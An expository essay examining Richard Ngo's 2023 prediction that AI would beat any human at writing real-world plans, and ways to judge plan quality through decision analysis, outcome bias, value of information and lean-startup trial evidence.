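# Whether AI makes better business and real-world plans than any individual human, and how to judge plan quality

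## A 2023 prediction about AI and real-world plans

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo made ten predictions about artificial neural networks for the end of 2025. One was that they would "beat any human at writing down effective multi-step real-world plans", which he thought was more than 50% likely. Neural networks are programs that learn their abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A plan describes which actions to take, and when, to reach a goal such as opening a second shop or rescuing a factory that is losing money.

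Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher. According to the notes for an interview on the podcast *Manifold*, he previously worked at OpenAI on a governance team that forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. He wrote that his predictions used no inside information from OpenAI and came mostly from intuition. He expected most of them to come true in about two years, but set the deadline at 2.75 years because other people would grade them by different standards. He didn't promise that every prediction would be right. Someone who holds ten claims at 60% each should expect about four to fail, so a miss on plans alone would be weak evidence about Ngo's skill as a forecaster.

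The neural networks relevant here are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and answer written requests. An LLM can write a plan for a business from a description of it. An agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, so it can also try to run the business. Researchers often compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Business plans have no answer key to score them against, which is a large part of why Ngo's claim is hard to test.

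### What the prediction covers

The claim about plans proved controversial, and Ngo added some clarifications. In the first, he conceded that writing down plans "doesn't get you very far", because the best plan is often something like: try X, see what happens, iterate. If so, much of the value comes from trying things, and the written plan might be only one line long. An AI could write the best plans and still be of limited use to a shopkeeper who has to find out for herself what sells.

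He also explained that the AI has to beat any one human across many domains, not the best human in each. For example, it could be worse than the best restaurateur at planning restaurants and worse than the best shipowner at planning for ships, as long as it did better overall than any single person who had to plan for both.

Ngo's "many domains" did not mean literally all of them, and he gave business planning as an example. He predicted that AI would make better business plans than any individual human could, averaged across all the businesses that have ever hired the management consultancy McKinsey. AI could do worse than an industry veteran for some of those clients and still have the higher average. The comparison is with one person, not a team of consultants. This is more a thought experiment than a test, since no single person has written plans for all those companies and so there is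 no human score to compare with.

A commenter who was not a native English speaker asked whether the word "any" meant every human or one picked at random. Another replied that it usually means each person individually, though perhaps not groups working together, and that this is a much higher bar than a random person.

In the same post, Ngo listed things that the best humans would still do better than AI at the end of 2025, though much more slowly. They included writing novels, making scientific breakthroughs, typical manual labour and "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". So he expected AI to be better than humans at writing plans but not at carrying them out. The failure of an AI-run business would count against his prediction about planning only if the plan itself was at fault.

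### The framework behind it

Ngo based his line between writing and doing on a way of measuring AI progress that he had worked out two years earlier. The usual measure was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Morris and colleagues (2023) describe as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Ngo thought a single threshold became less helpful as systems got closer to it, so he proposed a sliding scale. For any length of time t, such as an hour, an AI counts as a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has only that long to work. The time limit applies only to the humans, and Ngo set aside how much computing power the AI uses.

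| Time t for the human expert | Examples of what the AI must do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia, recognising objects in images, basic physical intuition |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
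| 1 month | Carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup, supervising large projects |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Carrying out a plan sits near the bottom of this table. Ngo's reason was that staying coherent over a long period is very hard, even for humans. He saw further obstacles for LLMs. The longer a model works on a task, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather fewer examples. Writing a plan avoids some of these problems because the model can finish the document before unexpected events can interfere.

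The dates are rougher. In 2023 Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. In the comments he made what he called a "very haphazard" guess that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. At that pace, t would go from one minute to one hour in a little under three years, which fits his estimate, but would take more than five years to get there from one second. By the same guess, coherence over several days was six to seven years off, around 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that growth would start slowly and then accelerate as AI began to speed up AI research. He said that by the end of 2027 AI would do whatever it could not do by the end of 2025, except possibly manual labour.

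The prediction that AI will make better plans than *any human* goes further than this framework, in which a t-AGI beats *most experts*. Ngo's rule of thumb was that the first system to reach 100 times t would be far better than any human at tasks that take time t. If a decent business plan takes an expert a day, the rule predicts a superhuman planner once there is a 100-day AGI, which Ngo did not expect by 2025. A system might need much less than a hundredfold margin to beat every human narrowly. If anything closes the gap, it is the averaging across domains, because no human is an expert in every industry.

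Ngo extended the notation to groups with "(t,n)-AGI", a system that beats any n humans working together for time t. His prediction about plans compares AI with individual humans, so n is one. He did not predict that AI would beat a whole consulting team, which would require a larger n.

Some readers doubted that time was the right measure. Steven Byrnes argued in the comments that LLMs would never be able to do some month-long work, such as research on a novel kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), but might soon be able to summarise an enormous book. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than one would otherwise think.

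### How such predictions get scored

Forecasts about AI are easiest to grade when they name a benchmark, because the score shows who was right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews such forecasts, including some for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. But the score doesn't show how much the benchmark matters. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting slow benchmark progress, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

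Ngo's prediction about plans named no benchmark, so somebody has to judge whether it came true. People try to make such judgments on Manifold Markets, a website where users bet play money on questions that other users write. One market there, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, took up another of the ten predictions, that neural networks would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. It resolved NO on 17 January 2026. Traders had put the chance at 25% at one point before the deadline and at 14% later.

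The rules relied heavily on the judgment of the market's author, who promised to invite counterexamples, judge them personally, and allow 48 hours of discussion before deciding. To keep the contest fair, the author would count Manifold users as typical white-collar workers unless they had some very unusual skill, and would not bet. Traders still argued about what a "computer task" was. Using email to schedule a meeting counted, but making a video call to the boss while pretending to be in the office did not. One user described adding an auto-save feature to some table filters at work, which would take someone who knew the company's code five or ten minutes but which the user believed no LLM of the time could do. The author agreed that this would count. The obstacle was local knowledge more than skill, and a business plan can also depend on local knowledge.

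The NO does not settle whether AI makes better plans, because the ten-minute prediction covered *any* task and a single counterexample could make it false. One trader observed that the question measured worst-case performance. The claim about plans concerns average quality, so it could hold despite a few terrible plans if the rest were good enough, and a few brilliant plans would not be enough to confirm it.

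Two more of the ten predictions got markets, with different kinds of rules. Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* requires real-world results. The AI must write at least 99% of the code, and the app must reach, for instance, 100,000 users or 1,000 people paying $10 each. At one point traders put the probability at 29%. We could test a plan in a similar way, using revenue instead of users, although sales depend on much more than the plan.

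The other market, Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, relies on Ngo's judgement. In January 2026 he was to be asked whether people preferred the AI's reviews when they could not see who wrote them and, separately, whether the AI was good at spotting important errors in papers. If his answers differed, the market would resolve at 50%. It stood at 73% at one stage. A trader explained why the answers could differ with an analogy from airport security. A scanner that always reports "no bomb" is right about nearly every bag, but it is useless because its purpose is to find the rare bag that contains one. Similarly, a plan can read well throughout and still depend on a licence that the city will never grant.

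No market or formal verdict on the prediction about plans has surfaced. A market may exist, because a commenter on another copy of Ngo's post reported having written a set of markets on the predictions when they first came out, none with much money in it. The closest verdict is on a broader claim, Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts every year, rated it mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, with the caveat that "jagged capabilities" (great strength at some tasks and weakness at others) make it hard to evaluate. Taylor also found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who publish bold near-term forecasts tend to expect a lot from AI.

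### What the claim leaves open

Ngo's prediction leaves "effective" undefined. An effective plan might be one that experienced judges prefer, or one that improves the business's results. These two standards can lead to different verdicts, because bad luck or an economic boom can affect results regardless of the plan's quality.

The phrase "any human" is also unclear. The McKinsey example requires a person who could plan for hundreds of unrelated companies, but leaves open how much time that person gets and whether they may consult someone who knows the industry. An AI might easily beat even a superb generalist who had an afternoon per company and no outside advice, but probably not one who had a month and good contacts.

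The last gap concerns the executor, meaning the person, organisation or AI system that carries out the plan. A plan that suits a company with its own lawyers and a year's cash could ruin a two-person shop, so nobody can judge a plan without knowing who will carry it out. The executor may also be an AI agent. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project judged its earlier description of 2025's agents, as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, to be broadly accurate. A plan for such an agent might need more checks and fewer steps than one for a competent manager.

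## What makes a real-world plan effective

Ngo did not say what makes a plan "effective", but decision analysis has a way to make the word precise. Ronald Howard helped found this field in the 1960s to help people choose well when they can't be sure what will happen. Applied to plans, its approach gives a simple definition. Plan quality is the result we can expect from a plan, given who carries it out, what resources they have, and what people knew when they made it. As a formula:

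Q = Σ P(o | plan, E, R, I) × V(o)

Q is the plan's quality, o is one possible outcome, such as "the new shop closes within a year", and Σ means adding up the terms for all possible outcomes. P(o | plan, E, R, I) is the probability of that outcome if the executor (E) carries out the plan with the given resources (R), judged from the information available at the time (I). V(o) is how much the outcome is worth to the person the plan is for.

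Suppose a café owner plans to open a second branch, with a 60% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing $80,000. Then Q is 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $80,000, or $28,000, and the plan is better than doing nothing. But if the loss would also bankrupt her first café, which is worth another $120,000 to her, the bad outcome costs $200,000 and Q drops to −$20,000.

Plan quality also depends on the information available. According to *Engineering Good Decisions* (OR/MS Today, 2026), a tribute to Howard by four of his colleagues, he thought a probability reflects what somebody knows, not an objective frequency. So two people with different information can value the same plan differently without either making a mistake. A fair contest between an AI and a human should give both the same facts, or treat finding the facts as part of the job. It should also judge plans using the probabilities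 that the information supports, not the planner's own, because otherwise planners could make their plans rate higher just by being overconfident.

### Goals, forecasts and impressive documents

Businesses often confuse planning with forecasting and with setting goals, according to *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an OTexts textbook on forecasting. A forecast is the most accurate prediction the available information allows. A goal is what one would like to happen. Planning means working out which actions would make the forecast match the goal. If a baker expects to sell 200 loaves a day next spring and wants to sell 300, her plan is what she intends to do to sell the other 100.

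In McKinsey Quarterly's *The perils of bad strategy*, strategy scholar Richard Rumelt describes the head of a graphic-arts company who mistook a goal for a plan. His "20/20 plan" was to grow revenue by 20% a year with a profit margin of at least 20%. When Rumelt asked what would have to happen for the company to get there, the man talked about the will to win. He had named a desirable outcome but no actions that would make it likely. A long list of actions can be just as empty. Rumelt also met the mayor of a small city whose strategic plan had 47 strategies and 178 action items, including one to "create a strategic plan".

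A plan can also be detailed and professional and still leave out the most serious problems. In July 1979 the planners at International Harvester, an American maker of trucks and farm machinery, produced a thick corporate plan that discussed every market segment. It projected that the company's share of the farm equipment market would rise from 16% to 20%. It didn't mention that the factories were grossly inefficient or that the company had the worst labour relations in American industry. After a six-month strike, the company began to fall apart. The plan would have been bad even without the strike, because it left out problems that had already held profit margins to about half those of competitors.

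Rumelt thinks a good strategy has a diagnosis of the problem, an overall approach to it, and actions that fit together. His example is the chipmaker Nvidia in the 1990s. It was losing a race for faster graphics chips, so it decided to release a new one every six months instead of every eighteen, and set up three development teams on overlapping schedules. This is a useful checklist for reading a plan, but his evidence for it is weaker than it looks. His main examples of good strategy, Nvidia and Admiral Nelson at the Battle of Trafalgar, both won, and choosing winners as examples leaves out well-made strategies that failed.

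### Why a puzzle is easier to judge

AI researchers worked on planning for decades before LLMs, often using puzzles such as getting a robot to stack blocks in a certain order. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) pointed out that the first planning programs worked in well-behaved simulated worlds, where one could prove that a list of actions would reach the goal. The rules of such a world are known, and nothing happens unless the robot does it. A plan therefore either always works or always fails, and a program can find out which by going through the steps, which makes these puzzles convenient for benchmarks.

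Real-world conditions can change while someone is carrying out a plan. Agre and Chapman imagined someone walking through a kitchen door to fetch a pen. The door might be closed, or there might be another pen on a desk just outside. A sensible person would change the plan in either case. A planner can add an instruction for the closed door, but can't anticipate every convenient pen that might turn up.

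Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, describe strategic business decisions as complex, high-stakes, partly irreversible and often unprecedented, with late and noisy feedback. A company that builds a factory for a new type of battery may not learn for years whether this was a mistake, and by then it can't get most of the money back. We can only estimate how well its plan is likely to go, because we can't check it like the solution to a puzzle.

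### Hard cases for the definition

A plan's quality depends on the odds when someone chooses it, so a reckless plan is still bad if it happens to pay off. Suppose a shop owner spends her $50,000 payroll fund on a fad product that has a 5% chance of bringing in $500,000 and is otherwise worthless. On average the stock brings in $25,000, which is $25,000 less than she spent, so the plan's quality is −$25,000 even if she gets rich. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* describes another bad choice followed by good luck, in which someone saves nothing for years, then inherits money the day before a tree falls on their car.

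Even a brilliant plan may be useless to someone who lacks the people to carry it out. At Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson's fleet was outnumbered, and instead of lining up opposite the enemy as was usual, he sent two columns of ships straight through their line. This put his leading ships in great danger, but he was counting on the enemy's less-trained gunners to shoot badly in a heavy swell, and on his own more experienced captains to win the confused fight that followed. If the French and Spanish had tried the same manoeuvre, they would have faced better gunners and had less experienced captains. Someone who reads the plan without knowing about the two crews can't tell whether it is any good.

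How much detail a plan needs depends on who will carry it out. "Talk to twenty hospital buyers and build what they would pay for" might be enough for an experienced founder, but a beginner would not know whom to call. Agre and Chapman argued that a planner should ideally deal only with the matters that the executor can't handle alone. More detail can do harm, because it settles in advance questions that the executor could answer better on the spot. A judge who gives higher marks to longer plans may therefore be rewarding detail that doesn't improve them.

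It is harder to say what to do with a sound plan that no one will adopt. The National Academies' guide *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), which draws on the experience of transport officials, includes practicality among the marks of a good decision. A choice that fits all the facts and values can still be a disaster if employees, politicians or the public won't accept it. According to OR/MS Today, Howard's colleagues found that getting people in large companies to commit to a decision took a lot of participation and conflict resolution, even after the best option was clear.

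We can handle this by separating the value of a plan once adopted from the value of handing it to somebody. If a is the chance that they adopt it, and they otherwise carry on as before, then:

value of handing over the plan = a × Q(plan) + (1 − a) × Q(carrying on as before)

If carrying on as before adds no value, a plan that would be worth $1 million if adopted, but has only a 10% chance of adoption, has an expected value of $100,000. A more modest plan worth $300,000 with an 80% chance of adoption has an expected value of $240,000. Someone choosing an adviser should care about expected value, while someone comparing ideas should care about the value if adopted. Persuasive writing raises the chance of adoption, which is good if the plan is better than carrying on and bad if it is worse. An AI that wrote very persuasive but mediocre plans could therefore do more damage than one whose mediocre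 plans went unread.

The first step of a plan may also be to find something out. A contingent plan says what to do next depending on what one has observed. For example, the plan might be to run a stall for a month, sign a lease if it sells more than 50 lunches a day, and otherwise stop. This leaves open whether there will be a restaurant, but we can still apply the same formula by adding up the outcomes of signing and of stopping, each weighted by how likely it is. The National Academies guide likewise counts it in a decision's favour if the strategy can change when new information comes in. Testing first can save the cost of a bad lease, an advantage that judges would miss if they compared only the boldness or completeness of the final business.

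### Why one outcome says little

Nobody can observe a plan's quality directly. People see its outcome, which depends heavily on luck. A restaurant with a good plan can open a month before the town's main employer shuts down. The same restaurant can also fail because of poor execution, such as bad cooking. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) explains that we usually see only the results of the option someone chose, not those of the options they rejected. A plan that made $50,000 can therefore look like a success even if an alternative would have made $200,000.

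A single result is only weak evidence of a planner's skill. Suppose one planner's ventures succeed 40% of the time and another's 30%, and a plan is equally likely to be from either. The chance that the better planner wrote it rises from 50% to 57% if the venture succeeds, and falls to 46% if it fails.

Decision analysts distinguish between a good decision and a good outcome, a distinction Ward Edwards called "a very familiar elementary point" in 1984. Poker players use the word "resulting" for calling a play bad because it lost the hand. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments and found that people judge the same decision more favorably when it turns out well. They called this effect outcome bias.

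In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the difference was 0.70. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven also gave higher ratings when the outcome was good.

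Medicine is complicated, and the students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So even in the rare situation where we know what the alternative would have produced, that knowledge can mislead us if we judge the choice by one spin of the wheel.

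In the final experiment, which is closest to the problem of choosing a planner, 111 students in a class on decision-making said whether they would let a classmate pick card decks for them, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, but less sensible after a win, because a red card suggests that it has more. Yet the students trusted the luckier classmate more, despite the worse reasoning. When the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them decide and only one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

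These were small groups of students, but a larger study found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are, and a gap of one is large.) Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even they showed a gap of 0.64. The replication used a single scenario, so the bias may not be this large elsewhere. But people who judge an AI's business plan after hearing how the business did are likely to let the result influence their judgment of the plan.

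Outcomes still provide some evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey thought it reasonable to use them when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. If all we hear about a space shuttle is that it exploded, we should suspect a bad decision somewhere. They also noted that we can learn about the odds from outcomes in a series of similar decisions. Similarly, the Decision Education Foundation says that consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. But we need many decisions before the average means much.

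### How many ventures a fair test needs

Suppose we want to compare AI and human plans by carrying them out. We assign each venture at random to one or the other, and count how many succeed. Researchers commonly design such tests for 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that if the planners are equally good, the test has only a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. The second means that if a difference of the expected size exists, the test has an 80% chance of finding it. The number of ventures needed in each group is roughly:

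n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. To tell a 40% success rate from 30%, we get 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350 ventures per group. To tell 12% from 10%, we get 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.09) / 0.0004, or about 3,800. The number grows so quickly because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so a gap one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many ventures if nothing else changes. (Here the increase is only elevenfold, because results vary less when success is rare.)

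This is a serious obstacle to testing Ngo's prediction, which concerns a single human. If a plan takes a day to write, one person would need more than a year of working days to write 350 and about fifteen years to write 3,800. A trial could pool plans from many people, but it would then show only whether AI beats their average. Measuring profit instead of counting successes might reduce the number of plans needed, since profit reflects how well each venture did. But a few very profitable ventures can dominate the average, and then the test may need even more plans.

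### Four ways to measure plan quality

Because such trials are expensive, researchers mostly rely on substitutes. The cheapest is to have judges rate the text of a plan, preferably blind, meaning they don't know who or what wrote it. Another is to test foresight, meaning accuracy in predicting which option will do better. Researchers can test foresight on hundreds of real ventures without having to run any of them.

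Allen and McDonald argue that most early studies of AI and strategy used narrow, one-shot tasks, without competitors, delayed feedback or commitments that are hard to undo. They propose using the business simulations that strategy courses already use, where a player makes a series of decisions and has to deal with the results. A simulation can also start two planners from exactly the same position, which shows how a different plan would have done, at least inside the simulated world. The remaining option is to have someone carry out the plan for real.

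| Measure | What researchers do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the text | Judges score written plans | Whether the plan would work, and often who would carry it out |
| Testing foresight | The AI or person predicts which ventures or options will do better, and researchers compare this with the results | Inventing good options and turning them into steps |
| Simulating | The AI or person makes decisions in a model of a business | Whatever the model's designers left out, such as local knowledge or a supplier who lies |
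| Carrying out | A person, company or AI agent acts on the plan in the real world | What another plan would have achieved, unless there is a comparison group, and how much of the result was due to the executor |

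## When trying, observing and revising beats a written plan

Ngo conceded that the best plan is often to try something and iterate. If so, the value of writing a plan down depends on how much one can learn along the way and what one must give up to learn it.

A fixed plan is a list of steps that the executor follows whatever happens, unlike a contingent plan such as the one for the lunch stall. If observing took no time or money, the best contingent plan would always be at least as good as the best fixed one, because the executor could ignore what she saw. But observing usually takes time and money, and sometimes it isn't worth it.

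The simplest use of feedback is to repair mistakes. Suppose a plan for opening a food stall has ten steps, such as getting a permit and finding a supplier, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If a single failure ruins the plan, it works about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the owner notices every failure and can retry that step once, with the same 95% chance, a step fails only 0.25% of the time and the plan works about 97.5% of the time (0.9975¹⁰). To do as well without retries, a planner would have to make each step twenty times less likely to fail. The owner needs about half a retry, on average, over the whole plan.

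Longer plans gain even more. With fifty such steps, the chance of success is 8% without retries and 88% with them.

These figures assume that the owner can detect and undo every failure. If she misses one failure in five, the ten-step plan works only 89% of the time. They also assume that the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If the city refused the permit because it bans food stalls on that street, applying again won't help, so she needs to revise the plan.

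### What a test is worth

Feedback can also show whether an idea is any good. Suppose a company could launch a product that would gain $200,000 if demand is high and lose $80,000 if demand is low, and the chance of high demand is 30%. Launching at once is worth 0.3 × $200,000 − 0.7 × $80,000 = $4,000 on average, which is barely better than doing nothing.

For $10,000, the company could first try selling the product in one town. This test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether demand is high or low, and the company launches only if the answer is good. It then has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance of launching into high demand and a 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% chance of launching into low demand. Otherwise it drops the product. The whole plan is worth:

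0.24 × $200,000 − 0.14 × $80,000 − $10,000 = $26,800

The test adds $32,800 to the company's expected profit, before subtracting the test's price. This is the test's value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Even a perfect test would add at most $56,000, because a company that always knew the answer would make 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000 on average.

A planner whose own forecasts of demand are right 80% of the time can expect $36,800 without testing, because her forecast is as informative as the test and costs nothing. Suppose she also runs the test, and its errors are independent of hers. When the two agree, she does what she would have done anyway. When they disagree, they cancel out, so the chance of high demand is 30% again and launching is worth $4,000. The test changes her decision only if she expected low demand and the test went well, which happens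 16% of the time. It therefore adds 0.16 × $4,000 = $640, far less than it costs.

| Planner | Expected result without the test | Expected result with the test, after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| Has no forecast of her own | $4,000 | $26,800 |
| Forecasts correctly 60% of the time | $13,600 | $26,800 |
| Forecasts correctly 80% of the time | $36,800 | $27,440 |

Foresight and testing are thus partly substitutes. If nobody can run a test, the best forecaster here can expect $32,800 more than the planner with no forecast. If everyone can buy the test, her lead shrinks to $10,000, which is what the test costs, and the 60% forecaster loses her lead. An AI with excellent foresight would have its biggest advantage over people where tests are expensive or impossible.

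A test is worthless if no result would change the decision. If high demand were 90% likely, the company should launch even after a bad result in the town, so it should skip the test. Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro reach a related conclusion in *Theory-Driven Strategic Management Decisions*. In their formal model of decisions for which no past data exist, experiments are worth more when the decision-maker has more competing theories and is less sure of them.

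A forecast can only partly replace a test, because a test can reveal things nobody thought to forecast. A company that tries selling a product in one town might find that customers use it for something the company hadn't considered, and it might do better by selling the product for that use.

### Planners and experimenters

Scholars of management and government have argued for decades about how much to plan before acting. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, described two ways an administrator might make policy on inflation. With the "root" method, the administrator would rank all the relevant values, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy by how well it served them. With the "branch" method of successive limited comparisons, the administrator would compare a few options at a time and expect to do so again later.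 According to the summary in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, people who use the branch method choose their goals while analysing their options, instead of settling the goals first.

The formula for plan quality requires knowing how much each outcome is worth, which people may not know in advance. A mayor may find out how much she values quiet streets only when somebody proposes a night market. If people discover what they want by acting, even a planner with perfect foresight could write a plan for the wrong goal.

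Mintzberg and Waters (1985) placed real strategies on a continuum from deliberate to emergent. People choose a deliberate strategy before they act. An emergent strategy is a pattern that forms out of many separate decisions, as when a print shop accepts whatever work comes in and realises after two years that it specialises in menus. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, Mintzberg added that no formal technique can create a strategy, because strategy comes from synthesis, which analysis doesn't produce. He thought strategic planning should be called "strategic programming", since it works out the consequences of an existing strategy. If he was right, an AI could write excellent step-by-step documents and still lack the more valuable skill of creating a strategy. But his argument was about formal procedures in companies, and it leaves open whether an AI could do the synthesis.

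Other writers kept the written plan but used it to organise learning. *Discovery-Driven Planning*, by McGrath and MacMillan, opens with companies that lost heavily in unfamiliar markets. Disney's European theme park had lost more than $1 billion by 1994, Federal Express spent $600 million on a fax product called Zapmail before dropping it, and Polaroid lost $200 million on instant movies. McGrath and MacMillan thought managers could have prevented many such failures. Their method, which they illustrate with the Japanese company Kao's entry into floppy disks, makes managers write down their assumptions and investigate those that could make the venture fail. In a later piece, also called *Discovery Driven Planning*, McGrath explains that the aim is to learn as much as possible for as little money as possible, until managers either find the right answer or stop while it is still cheap to do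 so.

The order of the tests can matter a lot. Suppose a venture needs two things to be true, each with a 50% chance, and one costs $1,000 to check while the other costs $50,000. Starting with the cheaper check costs $26,000 on average, because half the time it fails and the second check is unnecessary. Starting with the more expensive one costs $50,500 on average and leads to the same final decision.

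The best-known version of this approach is the "lean startup", which Eric Ries based on Toyota's manufacturing methods and popularised in a 2011 book. Founders build a "minimum viable product", a version just good enough to learn from, show it to customers and change course if the response is poor. A major change is called a "pivot". *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an entrepreneur in Dar es Salaam who wants to sell bottled gas to people who cook with charcoal. She turns each of her beliefs into a claim that might prove false, such as that households know charcoal is bad for their health. Then she interviews at least ten likely early customers, and may learn that families mainly want to cook faster while single people care more about price.

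### Why experiments need a theory

Steve Blank, another leading advocate of the lean startup, wrote that "business plans fail on contact with customers". Felin, Gambardella and colleagues (2019), in *Lean startup and the business model*, quote this and object that customers are a poor guide to products that don't exist yet. Founders who want quick answers will test whatever is easy to test, which tends to mean small improvements to familiar products. They may also misread the answers. Without a theory of why her business would create value, a founder can't tell which observations matter.

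In the gas example, ten households might all say they like gas, and the entrepreneur still wouldn't know why they burn charcoal. If her theory is that they can't afford the first cylinder, she could lend some households a cylinder and see whether they pay to refill it. If they don't, the obstacle is something else. This test costs more than the interviews but is much more useful for deciding what to do next.

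Bocken and Snihur, in a reply also called *Lean startup and the business model*, defend the method, arguing that its purpose is to reduce uncertainty and learn with others, not to come up with ideas. They add that new business models can emerge during the experiments. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Felin and colleagues accept that customer feedback can help with incremental products, and they quote Ries as saying that a theory lets one predict what will happen. Their argument also relies on companies such as Apple, which succeeded without asking customers what they wanted, while companies that ignored their customers and went bankrupt are cited less often.

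### Evidence from small firms and founders

In *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010) combined the conflicting results of earlier studies of business planning in small firms. They found that planning helped overall, but that the effect depended on how new the firm was and on its cultural environment. They recommended combining planning with learning instead of choosing between them.

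Comparing firms that plan with firms that don't teaches us little about planning, because the firms differ in other ways too. *Small Business Planning is Sticky but neither a Universal Practice* (2025), a paper from the Enterprise Research Centre, found no consistent link between planning and productivity. One group of older, highly productive exporters did no formal planning at all. But when the researchers used statistical models to estimate the effect of taking up planning, they found possible gains, especially for the smallest firms. An established exporter may do well without a plan because its managers already know what works, but planning could still help a beginner.

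Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who learns which method. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports the first trial of what its designers call the scientific approach, in which 116 Italian startups each got ten training sessions. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, added three trials in Milan, Turin and London, bringing the total to 759 firms. The same instructors taught the treatment and control groups the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and the business model canvas, a one-page summary of a business in nine boxes. But they pushed only the treatment group to explain why their businesses should work, derive hypotheses from the explanation and test them.

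A London founder who sold consumer electronics thought that customers know little about technology and just want to solve a problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others just as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

The researchers followed the firms for up to 16 months, or nine in London. Founders in the treatment group were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project, and gave up 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical pivot, meaning a major change to what they offered or to whom, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Their revenue was also €6,999 higher on average. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

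To explain the pattern, Camuffo and colleagues describe a founder who examines one idea at a time. She commits to an idea if she thinks its chance of success is above some threshold. Otherwise, she pivots if she expects the next idea to meet the threshold and quits if she doesn't. In their account, the training helps founders find better ideas, so they have less need to keep pivoting, but it also makes them more sceptical, which raises the threshold. The second effect seems to be stronger, so more of them quit.

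Quitting sooner is an improvement only if the abandoned projects were bad. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli) examined this using data on 382 founders from two of the trials. According to a review by some of the method's developers (Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, 2026, *Unleashing the value of a "scientific approach" to entrepreneurship*), the treatment group judged the value of their projects more accurately and lowered their expectations faster before giving up. They also had more new ideas and launched a higher proportion of their projects.

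The gain in revenue is less certain. Many firms earned nothing, while one increased its revenue by almost €1.5 million. In London, the treatment group earned €12,228 more on average, but revenue varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.164). Novelli and Spina's analysis of the same trial, included in the review by Camuffo and colleagues, used the logarithm of revenue to reduce the influence of a few very successful firms. It found no clear difference overall, with a slightly negative estimate. More developed businesses gained from the training, while less developed ones did worse than their counterparts in the control group. Teaching founders to test hypotheses might therefore mainly help those whose businesses are already more developed.

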